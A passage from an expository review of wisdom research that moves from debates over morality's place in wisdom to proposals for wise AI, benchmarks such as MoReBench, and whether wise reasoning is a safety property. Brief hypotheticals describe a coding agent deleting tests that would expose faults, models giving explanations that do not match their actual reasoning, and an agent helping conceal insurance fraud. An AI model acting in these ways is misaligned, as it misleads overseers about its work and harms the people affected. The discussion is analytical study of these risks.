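| Value relativism | 8.2 |
| Emotional regulation | 8.0 |

Humility was rated highest, with the moral items close behind. Most of the highly rated items fit one of the two halves of the common wisdom model. Empathy and emotional regulation do not, although these experts rated them almost as highly as fairness. The two surveys of the same field thus supported different lists, perhaps because they asked different people or in different ways.

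Glück was not sure the field needed a common model. When she began studying wisdom in 1999, the Berlin model was so dominant in research that it almost served as one, and she thinks the subject became richer when others proposed alternatives.

Other critics wanted a broader idea of wisdom. In *Only Half the Story*, Aldwin, Igarashi and Levenson (2020) objected that the task force's model covered only practical wisdom. The half they found missing was *sophia*, a more theoretical or contemplative kind that many traditions recognize, rather than morality. Dacher Keltner and Paul Piff wanted to include awe as a possible source of wisdom's moral grounding. If they are right, a person might come to care about humanity by looking at the night sky rather than by weighing interests.

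### The reply and its authors' own disagreements

Four members of the task force replied to the commentaries in *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom* (Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues, 2020). They kept both halves of the model and set out to clarify what morality meant in it. They argued that researchers needed a shared language because they often used one word for different things or different words for the same thing.

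According to Kristjánsson and colleagues, the model's defenders replied by asking which emotional skills the critics thought were missing. If the critics meant emotion regulation, the defenders said, perspectival metacognition already covered it, and if they meant empathy, that was more or less the same as taking another person's perspective. Glück had partly anticipated this answer, writing that if the model's parts implicitly included emotional skills, their names did not describe them well.

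The claim about empathy is also hard to reconcile with the petrol station negotiations, where sellers felt better treated by empathisers than by perspective-takers. Kristjánsson and colleagues add that taking someone's perspective shows how that person sees a situation, but not whether she sees it correctly. Ines, for example, can understand why her father thinks he drives well without knowing whether he does.

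Ten people signed the model's definition, which begins with the words "morally-grounded", but some of them reported in a separate paper that they disagreed about morality. Ardelt thought the moral half did not go far enough and asked for "compassionate love". Brienza doubted "whether wisdom requires moral grounding, even in theory". Grossmann took a position between them, writing that the idea of moral grounding was underspecified and needed more work.

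### Practical wisdom as an alternative

Kristjánsson and colleagues, a team of psychologists and philosophers, admired the model but thought its moral half had almost no content. They proposed to develop that half by returning to *phronesis*, Aristotle's practical wisdom, in a form that psychologists could measure. Their version has four functions.

The constitutive function is the ability to see what matters morally in a situation. Ines would notice, for instance, that reporting her father to the licensing authority behind his back raises a question of honesty as well as safety. The integrative function handles conflicts between virtues. When he asks whether she has ever been frightened in his car, honesty and kindness suggest different answers, but she may find one that is both kind and truthful. Kristjánsson and colleagues accept that a compassionate white lie is sometimes right, so one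 virtue can give way to another.

The "blueprint" is a person's understanding of what makes a life go well. Ines might believe that old people should make their own choices for as long as they safely can. Finally, emotional regulation brings feelings into line with judgment. If Ines is furious when her father scrapes a gatepost, she can ask herself why, and perhaps realise that she is mostly afraid. The aim is to find out whether the anger fits what happened, not to suppress it.

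Kristjánsson and colleagues argue that their model explains why wise people act. They call perspectival metacognition "inert, unmotivated, and unmotivating", because a person can understand every point of view and do nothing. In their model, motives come partly from the emotions that belong to each virtue. A just person, for example, wants people to get what they deserve. Motives also come from the blueprint, because someone with an idea of a good life wants to live it.

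The task force could answer that moral aspirations are motives too. Kristjánsson and colleagues reply that these aspirations are too vague to guide anyone. Suppose Ines and her brother have to share the driving for their father, and both want to balance their interests. They might divide it according to who has more free time, because that is fair. They might look only for what keeps the family happy, even if it inconveniences everyone else. They might do only what the law requires, which could be nothing. Or her brother might agree to drive on Sundays if she lends him money. All of these balance somebody's interests, but they are morally very different.

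The lists of moral aims also vary. According to Kristjánsson and colleagues, the paper first mentions the balance of interests and shared humanity, and later adds "prosociality", or behaviour that benefits others. The University of Waterloo, where Grossmann works, named shared humanity, the common good and the pursuit of truth when it announced the model. Kristjánsson and colleagues object that prosocial behaviour need not be moral. Someone may do good by unthinkingly copying others, and someone rightly angry about an injustice may upset everyone in the room.

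Kristjánsson and colleagues trace the vagueness to psychologists' reluctance to take sides on moral questions, and describe two ways psychologists can hide that they have taken one. One is to use words such as "mature" or "adaptive", which sound neutral but can reflect the psychologist's values. For example, a psychologist who values patience may call a person mature for waiting for a larger reward. The other is to let participants say what they consider moral and only record their answers. Kristjánsson and colleagues think this is not neutral either, because it assumes that individuals should choose their own morality. That is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to have no values, though a psychologist may ask participants only to learn what they believe.

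Kristjánsson and colleagues are largely right in their criticism of the moral half of the consensus, but its vagueness may also explain why ten people could sign it. They favour moral realism, the view that there are moral facts which do not depend on anyone's opinion. If the task force had required its members to accept this, it would probably have lost some of them. Having a blueprint also does not make a person good, since the dishonest adviser has one whose goal is a house by the sea. To exclude him, Kristjánsson and colleagues need the virtues, and they need to be right about which character traits are virtues.

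They hesitate to add particular feelings to the definition, whereas Ardelt includes compassion. If compassion belongs to wisdom, they ask, why not also righteous anger at injustice or a healthy pride in one's achievements? They also ask what would keep compassion in check if it were part of the wisdom that regulates other emotions. For example, a compassionate daughter might let her father keep driving because she cannot bear to see him cry.

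A pilot study they published in 2021 offers some early evidence for their model. The four functions fitted statistically as parts of one broader quality, and people who had more of it also scored higher on a measure of prosociality. The researchers used prosociality as a stand-in for moral behaviour, which is awkward, since they criticise the task force for not distinguishing the two. They want further studies to compare how well their measure and existing wisdom tests predict moral behaviour. They also suggest recording what people do without considering their motives, because otherwise a researcher could explain good actions by a quality defined as acting well for good reasons.

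The psychologist Daniel Lapsley doubts that good aims are enough for wisdom, because people so easily misjudge their own aims. In *The Moral Purpose of Wisdom*, he starts from a passage in T. S. Eliot's poem *Little Gidding* about an old person who sees, too late, that what he took for virtue had harmed others. Drawing on the philosopher John Kekes, Lapsley argues that people who do evil usually disguise it from themselves. Even if they know that cruelty is wrong, they see their own cruelty as justice and their selfishness as claiming what they are owed. He thinks psychological accounts of wisdom miss this, and that wisdom must include a habit of examining one's idea of a good life.

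Metacognition has a moral role because someone who sincerely wants to balance everyone's interests may still overrate his own, and he will discover this only by examining his own thinking. It does less to correct someone who has examined his consistent but immoral aims and is content with them.

### What scholars said in 2021

A year after the model appeared, the organisers of an international wisdom conference asked a wider group about morality. *2021 International Wisdom Summit Survey* (Grossmann, 2021) reports the answers of 135 scholars, including 62 professors; the rest were doctoral and postdoctoral researchers or students. They came from psychology, moral philosophy, education and cognitive science, and about a third named wisdom as their field.

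Almost half of respondents said that morality is necessary for wisdom. About a quarter called it a precursor, meaning that it comes before wisdom and leads to it. About one in six said that wisdom is sufficient for morality, and very few said that morality is sufficient for wisdom.

Strictly speaking, these figures are inconsistent. If morality is necessary for wisdom, then every wise person is moral, so wisdom is sufficient for morality. Everyone who accepted the first claim should also have accepted the second, but far fewer people did. Respondents probably understood the words more loosely. They may have taken "necessary" to mean an ingredient, as eggs are necessary for an omelette, and "sufficient" to mean a cause, as if becoming wise would make a selfish person good.

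The respondents' comments support this reading. Those who called morality necessary were more likely to describe it as part of wisdom, while those who did not were more likely to say that wisdom leads to morality. Grossmann suggests that people who thought wisdom sufficient may have been thinking of a self-interested person who cooperates because it benefits them in the long run, much as Nora does when she keeps recommending Amit.

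Opinion also varied by field. Most moral philosophers and wisdom scholars considered morality necessary for wisdom, and they were more likely to think so than moral, social and personality psychologists or cognitive scientists. Grossmann wonders whether some of them had "skin in the game", since a philosopher who studies virtue has a professional interest in its importance. A psychologist who studies metacognition could likewise have an interest in its importance.

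In answer to another question, more than half of 92 scholars wrote that wisdom depends on moral intentions, and fewer than half wrote that it depends on moral actions. Most of them could therefore still call the honest adviser wise after a crash.

Of 152 people asked about the common wisdom model, only 43 (28%) knew it. They most often agreed with its emphasis on metacognition. They were less united on morality. Some wanted more detail about it, and others considered it irrelevant to wisdom. When 107 respondents chose the characteristics most central to wisdom, the three most popular were open-mindedness toward other perspectives, the pursuit of truth and epistemic humility. The task force had classed the pursuit of truth as a moral aim, so scholars who disagree about "morality" may partly disagree about what the word covers.

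Grossmann acknowledges that the survey was neither systematic nor comprehensive. The organisers ran it only in English, during the pandemic and at the start of an academic year, when many scholars were busy. The survey found "almost half", but the share across the whole field could easily be a minority or a clear majority. The survey is better evidence that scholars disagree, a finding that a more careful sample would be unlikely to overturn.

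### The turn toward process

Grossmann (2026), in *A wiser society, one person at a time?*, recalls that he and his co-host decided to ask every guest on their podcast whether morality is necessary for wisdom. Kachhiyapatel and Grossmann (2025), in *The moral blueprint is not necessary for STEM wisdom*, argue against the view that people become wise in science and technology by learning morals and ethics. They think that skills such as integrating perspectives and adapting to context matter more, and that prosocial behaviour may result from wise judgment or reinforce it without being necessary for it.

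One of Kachhiyapatel and Grossmann's four reasons is that people who moralise more, by treating an issue as a matter of right and wrong, also tend to reject scientific claims, polarise politically and hold extreme values. This is a good warning against moral certainty, but it is weak evidence against having moral aims, because a doctor can care about her patients without believing that everyone who disagrees with her about a vaccine is wicked.

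They also use folk theorems, general results about repeated games like Nora and Amit's, to argue that metacognition can produce prosocial behaviour without a prior moral commitment. As before, this does not protect Rosa or the widow.

They next argue that moral values often compete, so people need metacognition to choose between them. The person with the wedding rings illustrates this. But people who need metacognition to choose between values still need the values. Kachhiyapatel and Grossmann write that metacognition balances competing interests "for the common good". If that is its purpose, it already involves a moral aim.

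Finally, they point out that scientists in many fields need wisdom where no moral question arises. Suppose an astronomer must choose between two ten-year projects. One will almost certainly produce a modest result, while the other could change astronomy or produce nothing. She needs to know the limits of her knowledge, listen to colleagues who disagree and imagine how the field will look when she finishes. It seems natural to call a good choice wise, whatever she thinks about the common good.

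This is their best argument, although philosophers who define wisdom as knowing how to live would probably call the astronomer's choice good scientific judgment. Even if she is wise, her example shows only that some problems require no moral aim. Ines's problem is different because the neighbour's children could get hurt. So is the problem of an engineer who has to decide whether a bridge is safe enough to open.

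The word "blueprint" also makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Kachhiyapatel and Grossmann conclude that wisdom does not come from "prescribed moral codes". Kristjánsson and colleagues would agree, since by a blueprint they mean an understanding of a good life that people revise with experience, and they deny that anyone can turn practical wisdom into a formal procedure. Wisdom could therefore require caring about the right things without requiring any moral code. Kachhiyapatel and Grossmann do discuss the objection that, without a blueprint, a Machiavellian could use wisdom for immoral ends, which the case of the dishonest adviser illustrates.

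Other recent work emphasises process. *Cultivating wisdom through metacognition* proposes that people learn to reflect on and regulate their thoughts, goals and emotions, because imitating admirable people or relying on habit often fails when a problem is new. The most prominent example is Grossmann and Weststrate's *Navigating the Unknown*, a new chapter for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, which describes a shift in research away from rare wise people and "desired outcomes" and toward the processes that support sound judgment under uncertainty.

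Grossmann and Weststrate divide the subject into folk theories and perspectival metacognition. Folk theories are what a culture hands down about wisdom, including proverbs, stories, admired people and standards of judgment. Perspectival metacognition regulates which of these a person uses and when. It would help Ines decide whether "honesty is the best policy" or "some things are better left unsaid" fits a conversation with her father.

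The chapter's abstract lists cooperation, good relationships and reduced polarisation as things that research has linked to wise processes. Moral aspirations were half of the definition in the 2020 model, whereas the chapter presents these social benefits as findings. The change has a clear scientific advantage because researchers can test whether wisdom is connected to concern for others without circularity.

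Moral values can still enter through the folk theories. Ines learns from her culture's standards of judgment that she owes something to her father and to the children in the road. But cultures have other standards too, and the dishonest adviser may have grown up hearing that business is business. He can choose the saying that fits his situation as skilfully as Ines does, and metacognition will improve his choice only if he has some idea of what a better choice would be.

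### Agreement on a part

Suppose Anna thinks wisdom requires humility and compassion, Ben thinks it requires humility and fairness, and Clara thinks it requires only humility. All three would tick "humility" in a survey, and a researcher could truthfully report that they agreed on it. But Anna and Ben believe that a humble person can be unwise. If the researcher then defined wisdom as humility, she would be presenting Clara's view as everyone's.

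Perspectival metacognition is in much the same position as humility. Grossmann and Weststrate put it at the centre of wisdom, Glück accepts it as part of the core, and Kristjánsson and colleagues build metacognition into three of their four functions. In the 2021 survey, scholars who knew the common wisdom model agreed with this part of it most. But Glück, Ardelt, Kristjánsson and colleagues, and almost half of all the scholars in the survey do not think it is enough without moral aims.

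Partial agreement is still useful. A school can teach children to check what they know and to consider how a quarrel looks from the other side. Anna, Ben and Clara can all support these lessons for their own reasons, and they could agree on how to measure whether the lessons worked. They would disagree about who should win a prize for the wisest pupil, because Anna and Ben would want to know how the winner treats the other children.

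## Wise reasoning strategies as a design goal for AI, 2022–2026

Some researchers hope that AI developers, like schools, can teach good reasoning without first agreeing on everything that wisdom requires. *Engineered wisdom for learning machines* (Karlan and Allen, 2022), an early version of this idea, is mostly about the people who build and use AI. It opens with a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car had driven well, so the employee assigned to supervise it had mostly been looking at her phone. When a woman crossed the road with her bicycle, the software never recognised her as a pedestrian, and the car killed her.

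Karlan and Allen argue that practical wisdom helps people avoid such failures. They define it as broad knowledge and skill, combined with awareness of one's own limits and those of the situation. A loan officer with both would know that lending software may discriminate against minorities, and would review an application it had rejected. Designers need practical wisdom too. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, and withdrew it within a day because it had started posting racist and sexist messages. Anyone familiar with Twitter could have predicted this. Karlan and Allen stay "agnostic" about how much morality wisdom contains, although they want people who make decisions with AI to learn about the ethical issues.

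### Problems that calculation cannot solve

Johnson and colleagues, including Igor Grossmann and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, want the machine itself to reason wisely. They posted their proposal as a preprint in 2024 and published the final version in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026. In their view, people need wisdom for intractable problems, which calculation and similar methods cannot solve.

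Suppose Marta asks an AI assistant whether to lend her brother £20,000 to save his bakery. She and her husband have saved £30,000 towards a flat. Her problem is intractable in several of the ways that Johnson and colleagues list. She has no common scale for comparing loyalty to her brother with a home of her own. Nobody can give reliable odds on how a small bakery will do over the next two years. Lending the money may also change what she wants, since she might care less about the bakery if her brother misses a few payments. Other problems are intractable because they are unlike anything the person has met before, or because working out the best answer would take too long.

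The assistant has plenty of object-level strategies, each of which can propose an answer. The rule "family comes first" favours the loan, while "never lend what you cannot afford to lose" counts against it. A story about the bakery might explain that customers stayed away while the council dug up the road, and will soon return. A calculation from last year's accounts might show that it loses £900 a month. To manage these strategies, Johnson and colleagues propose six metacognitive ones, which make up what they call perspectival metacognition:

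| Strategy | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Knowing what one does and does not know |
| Scenario flexibility | Considering different ways that events could unfold |
| Context adaptability | Noticing how a situation resembles others or differs from them |
| Epistemic deference | Accepting the judgment of people who know more |
| Perspective seeking | Drawing on several points of view |
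| Viewpoint balancing | Recognising and integrating conflicting interests |

These strategies have three functions. One is to seek the inputs that the object-level strategies need. The assistant recognises that it does not know whether Marta's brother has other debts, so it asks her about this and about what her husband thinks. She replies that her brother owes £8,000 in tax, that her husband would agree to lend a smaller sum, and that her brother's accountant thinks the bakery can break even if it closes its second shop.

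The assistant must then resolve conflicts between strategies. "Family comes first" may suit a single emergency, such as a hospital bill, better than a business that could need more money in the spring. The roadworks have finished, so last year's losses may not predict this year's. The assistant defers to the accountant about the second shop because he has seen the books and it has not. It drafts a recommendation to lend £8,000 for the tax bill if the brother agrees to close that shop.

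Before answering, the assistant monitors the likely outcome. It checks whether Marta and her husband could still buy a flat if her brother repaid the money on time, late or never. It asks whether he has borrowed from relatives before, and learns that he took £5,000 from their mother and spent it on a holiday. It now suggests that Marta pay the tax office directly. In a similar example from Johnson and colleagues, a mother advises her quarrelling children to compromise but would question this advice if one child were taking advantage of the other. Monitoring the outcome therefore relies on some idea of what counts as taking advantage.

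Johnson and colleagues consider perspectival metacognition the main weakness of current AI. They acknowledge that models can monitor themselves to some extent, for instance by judging whether a step in an easy maths problem was correct. But models often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and misjudge the strength of their evidence. The studies cited for these failings date from 2024 and 2025, so they provide little evidence about the models of late 2026.

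### Strategies in place of values

Most work on AI alignment tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their users intend. Johnson and colleagues would instead, or in addition, align AI with the right strategies "rather than the 'right' values", putting quotation marks around "right" only when it describes values.

Their first reason is that people disagree about values. Some people want a chatbot only to give accurate information, while others also want it to avoid reinforcing harmful stereotypes. Cultures and religions differ over how to weigh happiness against liberty. Even people who agree that AI should increase well-being would have to choose between average and total well-being, and decide whether to care for the whole biosphere.

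They also argue that today's values may be wrong, since values have changed profoundly even in recent history. A machine adviser built in 1900 on the respectable opinion of the day might have told Marta to leave the loan decision to her husband. If millions of people had heard this from a machine they trusted, they might have taken longer to change their minds.

Johnson and colleagues suggest a bias toward inaction as one strategy that could work without agreed values. The AI would not take an action that risks harm according to any of several human norms, even if those norms conflict. If Marta told the assistant to transfer the whole £20,000 at once, it might hold back because many people think a wife should not spend joint savings without asking her husband. The AI would need metacognition to find out which norms apply and to avoid overconfidence. But waiting can also do harm, for example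 if the tax office will close the bakery on Friday.

Johnson and colleagues do not think reasoning strategies are enough on their own. They see AI systems as a new kind of agent in society, and want institutions such as governments and markets to channel conflicting interests, as they already do for people. In their view, both people and AI should let values evolve toward a "reflective equilibrium", in which people adjust general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. They also expect wise AI to be more reliable, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer.

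### What happened to the common good

Johnson and colleagues' preprint included the moral half of the common wisdom model in its summary, including an orientation toward the common good. But the glossary of the 2026 article mentions no aim when it defines wisdom as a suite of abilities for solving intractable problems, made up of object-level and metacognitive strategies.

The common good appears elsewhere in the article. In a box on theories of wisdom, the article accepts that concern for others is central to most models. Its conclusion presents this concern as a possible result of good reasoning. It states that people with wise metacognition are more oriented toward the common good, and that "perhaps wise AI would have these qualities too."

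For this, the paper cites the 2017 public goods experiments, whose measure of wise reasoning already included a search for compromise. Applying the result to AI adds another uncertainty, because the people in those experiments could feel guilt and shame, whereas the paper warns that AI may lack a shared emotional system with humans. If wise reasoners share more because reflection reminds them of how they would feel afterwards, a machine that used the same strategies without such feelings might not share more.

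Viewpoint balancing is a small example of the change. Johnson and colleagues credit the idea to Sternberg's balance theory but leave out the purpose he gave it, the common good. Marta's assistant can recognise that her husband wants a flat and her brother wants to keep his shop, but it still needs a reason to give one wish more weight than the other.

### Rewarding the strategy together with the answer

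AI developers usually train a model by adjusting it until its outputs score better. Johnson and colleagues point out that an output may then please a human judge for the wrong reasons. They suggest giving the model test cases, asking for both its metacognitive strategy and its answer, and rewarding only the correct combination.

Suppose someone sends a photograph of a mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat. It is harmless, but it looks just like a poisonous species in photographs. The table compares the two ways of rewarding a model's response:

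| Stated reasoning | Advice | Reward for advice alone | Reward for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph cannot settle this | Do not eat it | yes | yes |
| This is certainly the poisonous species | Do not eat it | yes | no |
| A photograph cannot settle this | Eat it | no | no |

Training on advice alone would reinforce the overconfident model as much as the humble one, while the joint reward distinguishes between them. Johnson and colleagues also suggest a two-step version in which the model learns first to recognise when a situation calls for humility and then to behave humbly.

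In either version, someone has to decide which strategies and answers are correct. That is easy for the mushroom, but two sensible trainers might disagree about Marta's loan. Johnson and colleagues propose either using what a wise human would do as the standard or judging whether the model's explanation of its choice is acceptable. Using a wise human brings back Aristotle's problem of how to identify one. Johnson and colleagues also note that models often give explanations that do not match how they reached their answers, so rewarding acceptable explanations could teach a model to write humble sentences without changing how it reasons.

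The authors also doubt that training will be enough. They suspect that people owe their metacognitive abilities mainly to evolution and learn object-level strategies mainly from experience. Current models may lack the necessary architecture, they write, just as a squirrel will never talk however much language it hears. They therefore suggest adding components to AI systems. One would make a model pause and reconsider whenever its confidence fell below a set threshold. Another would track how often each source of information had led to errors. A third would have independently trained AIs cross-examine a conclusion before the system accepted it.

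### Scoring the reasoning

A test of wisdom has to judge both a model's answer and how the model reached it. Johnson and colleagues would start from the tasks that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. Researchers would write new and more detailed dilemmas, because the published ones are probably in the models' training data. Human raters would score the responses by criteria set in advance, or other models would if their scores agreed. The dilemmas should include some that an AI might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

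*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test along these lines, with 1,000 moral dilemmas. In about three-fifths of them, the AI advises a person, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked to show affection. In the rest, the AI must decide for itself, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote a separate list of at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, 23,018 in all. A second expert reviewed each list. Every criterion carries a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A few criteria for Marta's dilemma might look like this:

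| Criterion | Weight | Does the response meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that the brother may have other debts | +3 | yes |
| Weighs the husband's claim on the savings | +2 | no |
| Suggests a practical next step | +2 | yes |
| Advises Marta to hide the loan from her husband | −3 | no |

This response gets 8 of 10 points because it also earns credit for avoiding the bad advice. In the real benchmark, the researchers use an AI model called gpt-oss-120b to check whether a response meets each criterion. They chose it because its grades agreed with those of experts almost as well as GPT-5's did, at about an eightieth of the cost.

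Chiu and colleagues scored the reasoning that 14 models wrote before answering, or a summary of it where the company kept the original private. The table shows the average share of criteria that the models satisfied:

| What the criteria cover | Share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
| Identifying the moral considerations | 52.7% |
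| Helping the person to deal with the dilemma | 50.1% |
| Explaining how the considerations bear on each other | 47.9% |

These figures average the individual models' results; the text of the paper gives somewhat lower ones. The models were good at avoiding harm but much weaker at weighing one consideration against another, which is closer to what Johnson and colleagues mean by wisdom. Moral scores barely correlated with scores in maths, coding or general knowledge. The largest model in a family never scored highest, perhaps because larger models write out fewer of their steps.

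The researchers also checked whether the criteria favoured particular conclusions. Experts wrote high-quality reasoning for opposite sides of 30 dilemmas, and the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. The difference was not statistically significant. This is encouraging for scoring reasoning without taking sides, though 30 dilemmas are too few to rule out a modest bias. About a quarter of the criteria concern whether the advice is helpful or harmless, rather than the reasoning process, and someone has to decide what counts as harm.

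Another 150 dilemmas tested whether models could reason within a given moral theory. The models averaged 65.9 for Kant's ethics of duty and 64.8 for utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for happiness, but 58.0 for Aristotle's virtue ethics.

### Are the models poor reasoners or the criteria too strict?

The experts scored 0.53 and 0.55, so even good reasoning may miss many of the criteria, at least in a response of about 500 words. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the criteria are part of the problem. The benchmark's instructions required each criterion to cover one point that most good responses would include, but many combined several demands or required a particular line of argument.

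Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the criteria that broke this rule, with Gemini 3.1 Pro checking the changes. This altered 44% of the 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. These scores are for the models' full answers, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier scores for reasoning.

| Model | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
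|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | 88.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (small) | 72.4 | 89.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B (small) | 69.7 | 89.0 |

The models that rewrote the criteria gained about as much as the others, so the rewriting does not seem to have favoured them. But looser criteria would raise every model's score whether or not its reasoning was good. The small models also scored almost as well as the large ones. Either moral reasoning needs much less computing power than most other skills, or the rewritten test mostly measures whether a response mentions the obvious points.

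In another comparison, Zhu and Lazar had models write criteria, as the experts had done. Lists by three leading models included between 84% and 89% of what the experts had listed. In the 100 dilemmas they examined most closely, 829 criteria about epistemic humility appeared only in the models' lists, and 285 appeared only in the experts' lists. This is good evidence that models can identify which considerations matter. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model might still fail in messier situations, where it has to pick out the relevant details itself, and that criteria of this kind cannot be used to test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning.

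Knowing that humility matters is also different from being humble. *MoReBench* gives credit for saying the right things about a dilemma, while *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) evaluates humility in AI agents that meet conflicting information. As its title suggests, a test that checked only for correct answers could miss a lack of humility. Similarly, the dishonest adviser could write excellent criteria for advising the widow without following them.

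### Stating the values openly

Some developers write down the values they want an AI to have. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its AI model Claude to have. It runs to 84 pages and names Claude as its primary audience, according to *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues). An earlier version was a list of separate principles. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it changed its approach because models need to understand the reasons for good behaviour to use good judgment in new situations.

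The constitution resembles the wise machines proposal in that Anthropic, too, rejects "a fixed set of 'correct' values" and prefers judgment to strict rules in most cases. But Anthropic defines good values as "genuine care and ethical motivation" combined with the practical wisdom to apply them. This combination resembles the two halves of the common wisdom model. It weakens the contrast that Johnson and colleagues draw between strategies and values, because a developer can give an AI a concern for other people without giving it a complete list of right answers.

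Anthropic keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would do serious harm, where judgment may be unreliable, or where people could exploit the lack of a fixed commitment. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) gives the example of a ban on helping with biological weapons, and reports that the company uses the constitution to create training data and rank responses. If the dishonest adviser asked Claude to help him get the widow's signature, a model that cared about her would have a reason to refuse, however politely he asked. One objection is that a single company chose the values for everyone who uses its product.

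In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) let members of the public choose instead. The paper follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for their own sake. For example, when someone chooses a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, her wish for a place where they can talk intimately reflects a value, while her need for it to be open is only a practical requirement.

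A chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI should answer three deliberately divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot turned each person's answers into a "values card", which describes what to pay attention to in that situation. Participants then compared pairs of cards and said which was wiser. The researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph", in which each link leads from one value to another that people consider wiser in the same context.

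Asking about particular situations seems to have reduced the disagreement. The cards included encouraging the girl to make her own choice and helping her find people with more life experience who could give her perspective, rather than slogans for or against abortion. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value was not ranked the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled these women experts.

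These results partly address the worry that people disagree too much for anyone to align AI with their values. However, they come from one country and three questions, and they show that participants liked the process without showing that the resulting advice was good. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to later work. The card about finding more experienced people closely resembles perspective seeking, which is on Johnson and colleagues' list of strategies, so a strategy on that list can also be one of a person's values.

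Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, proposes that an AI should question the goal it receives before pursuing it. He imagines a coding agent that is told to clean up a software project and deletes the tests that would have revealed the project's faults. His design, which he has not yet tested, requires the system to decide before it acts how far ahead to consider consequences, whose interests to count, and which losses would be irreversible, without silently ignoring any of these questions.

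Such a system would assess the dishonest adviser's request differently, because it would have to record that the widow stands to lose her savings and may never recover them. That record would not determine how much her loss should matter. Chang leaves hard cases to "legitimate human-governed revision", so people would still have to agree on who may set the values and how.

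## Whether wise reasoning in AI is a safety property or a general capability

A safety property lowers the risk that a system does harm at a given level of ability, as good brakes make a car safer without changing its engine. A general capability helps with any goal, including a harmful one. Memory, for example, helps a doctor recall a patient's allergies and a blackmailer recall a victim's secrets. Recording who stands to lose from a plan could be either, since it may lead an AI to take more care of those people or may only help it plan better.

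### Fewer mistakes

Suppose an AI agent orders medicines for a care home. One resident takes methotrexate for arthritis, a drug that patients normally take once a week and that can kill them if they take it every day. A clerk mistakenly records the dose as "daily". An agent that trusts the record orders seven times the usual amount. A wiser agent with the same knowledge of drugs notices that the order is far larger than last month's, recognises that it doesn't know whether the doctor changed the treatment, and asks a nurse before ordering anything.

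Johnson and colleagues think the main safety risks for now come from systems that fail the people who rely on them, such as a shoddy surgical robot or an AI that gives incompetent tax advice. They expect fewer such failures if an AI's confidence matches its accuracy, if it can predict where it will fail, and if it keeps checking its own performance. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language models, makes a similar case about medicine. An AI that admits it does not know can send a patient with conflicting test results to a clinician instead of guessing.

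Wise reasoning might also help when people word their instructions badly. In a parable by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Johnson and colleagues retell, an AI with the goal of making paper clips turns the Earth into paper clips and kills everyone in its way. People usually avoid such misunderstandings because common sense supplies the unstated assumptions. An AI with common sense could infer that the factory's owner only wanted clips she could sell. But this knowledge would stop the AI only if its goal was to do what she wanted, rather than simply to make paper clips.

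### Better plans for any goal

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which generalizes this point, more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with more or less any final goal. The thesis resembles Hume's view that reason serves desires and cannot correct them.

Whether the thesis extends from intelligence to wisdom depends on how one defines wisdom. On a substantive conception, an AI with terrible goals is not wise, however well it reasons. Johnson and colleagues' definition mentions no aims, so an AI could meet it and still have terrible goals. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so wise AI systems might still turn out to be mostly cooperative, as Johnson and colleagues hope on the basis of limited evidence about people.

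Now suppose Stefan starts billing an insurer for medicines his residents never received, and tells the agent to prepare the claims. The wiser agent recognises that it does not know how the insurer checks claims, and finds out. It notices that a claim for seven times the usual amount would look absurd, and reduces it. It asks Stefan which residents have relatives who read the statements. The skills that protected the resident with arthritis now make the fraud harder to detect.

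An agent that asks before acting may be asking for information or for permission. Asking for information helps it plan better, whatever it is planning. Asking for permission gives someone else the chance to stop it, which makes it safer if that person is honest. The bias toward inaction that Johnson and colleagues suggest is also closer to a safety property, because an agent that holds back whenever an action might do harm can get less done. Proposals for wise AI therefore combine skills that help with any goal and restraints that help with only some goals.

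Johnson and colleagues leave open whether people could turn wise AI to malicious ends, and whether wiser AI would counter this problem or make it worse. They concede that building wise AI would add risks compared with halting all AI progress, but they think it clearly preferable to the present course, in which developers make AI more capable without making it wiser. The comparison is reasonable if wisdom is added to capabilities that developers would build anyway, but it is less reassuring if wisdom is itself one more capability.

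### Correlating safety with ability

Researchers can partly test such questions by comparing many models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models score higher on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. If so, a company could train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as maths and reading. They rescaled the scores so that each test had the same average and spread, and found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination, called the first principal component, captured about 71% of the variation between models and gave each model a single capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking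 on capability.

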